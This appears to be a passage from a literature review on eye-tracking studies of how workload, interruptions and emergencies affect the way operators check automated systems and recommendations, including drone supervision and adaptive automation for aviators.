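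These results don't show how workload affected checks of the alarm, because the alarm lights were directly above the gauges and in the same AOI. A student who answered a red light at once and a student who first inspected all four gauges would both have stayed inside it. In the transition matrix, harder tracking made students less likely to leave the tracking task, but it made no substantial difference to how likely they were to leave the monitoring task once they were looking at it. That would fit with fewer visits to the alarm and gauges, each about as long as before. To learn more, a researcher would have to give the lights and the gauges separate AOIs, which works only if the gap between them is larger than the eye tracker's error.

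Workload can affect gaze even when it adds nothing to the screen. Gray and Schoelles kept the visual demands of a task constant while increasing the load on working memory, and people's fixations became more scattered. An operator's gaze entropy might therefore rise when they have more to remember, even if the aid, the data and the pace of events stay the same.

Gaze can also narrow after an interruption. In *Eye Tracking to Evaluate the Effects of Interruptions and Workload*, 41 people monitored emergency vehicles for changes. When there were many vehicles and frequent changes, people's eyes moved in shorter jumps and covered less distance per second just after an interruption than just before it. This did not happen when the workload was lower. Because the narrowing was temporary, a measure averaged over a whole session, as in the experiment with radio messages, could miss it. A recommendation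 that appears just after an interruption may get a poorer check than the same one a minute later. Researchers can test this by recording when each interruption ends and comparing coverage for recommendations that appear soon afterwards with coverage for the rest.

### Emergencies and automation that responds to workload

An emergency can combine several kinds of pressure. In *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation* (Maeng and Itoh, 2025), 40 people supervised a simulated drone that flew itself over a city until they chose to take control. The drone encountered an approaching bird, a flock of birds, a sudden strong wind and a burning building. The display had two AOIs, the drone's camera view and a control screen with a map.

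Neither GTE nor SGE differed significantly between the four emergencies, but the probability of looking from the camera view to the map did (p = 0.004). It was higher for the single bird and the fire than for the flock. Maeng and Itoh suggest that a flock moves so unpredictably that people have to keep watching it, which leaves less time for the map. This would resemble checking under pressure, when the event that demands a decision also keeps people from consulting a second source.

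The published statistics make the result hard to interpret. In a matrix of row probabilities, the probabilities of staying on the camera view and of leaving it add up to 1, so tests of the two must give the same F value, but the published values are 0.29 and 4.68. The two directions of movement do have the same F value (4.68), although they changed in opposite ways for the flock. That would happen if the two figures were shares of all switches between the displays and so added up to 1. But gaze has to alternate between two AOIs, so those shares can differ only because of where a recording begins and ends. The study is therefore weak evidence that transition probabilities detect changes that entropy misses.

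In some systems, workload determines what the automation does. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once: tracking, monitoring lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. A model continuously estimated their workload. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over, depending on the session. Once in control, it performed at about 80%, or 85% for tracking. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds.

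The extra panel increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002), although Vogl and colleagues had expected a decrease. Being able to choose when to hand over a task increased trust and reduced what they call over-monitoring of automated tasks. They used visual entropy as one sign of situation awareness and treated longer looks at an automated task as a sign of lower trust.

When workload varies, it is risky to interpret lower entropy as a sign that a pilot is less aware of the situation, or a look at an automated task as over-monitoring. In the experiment by Cui's group, a change in tracking difficulty was enough to change entropy. A look at an automated task can be a sensible check when the system performs at only 80%. To call it over-monitoring, a researcher would need to show that the look did more harm than it was likely to prevent.

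The display in the sessions with suggestions and the extra panel is close to what is needed to study verification under load. A switch in the lower left corner turns red to recommend handing over a task, and green to recommend taking one back when the workload estimate falls below a lower threshold. The panel on the right shows the estimate and thresholds, which are the evidence for these recommendations. A researcher could count gaze transitions between the switches and the panel after each suggestion, and compare suggestions made at high workload with those made at low workload. The comparison would be imperfect because the two kinds of suggestion are for opposite actions, and aviators may want more evidence before giving up a task than before taking one back.
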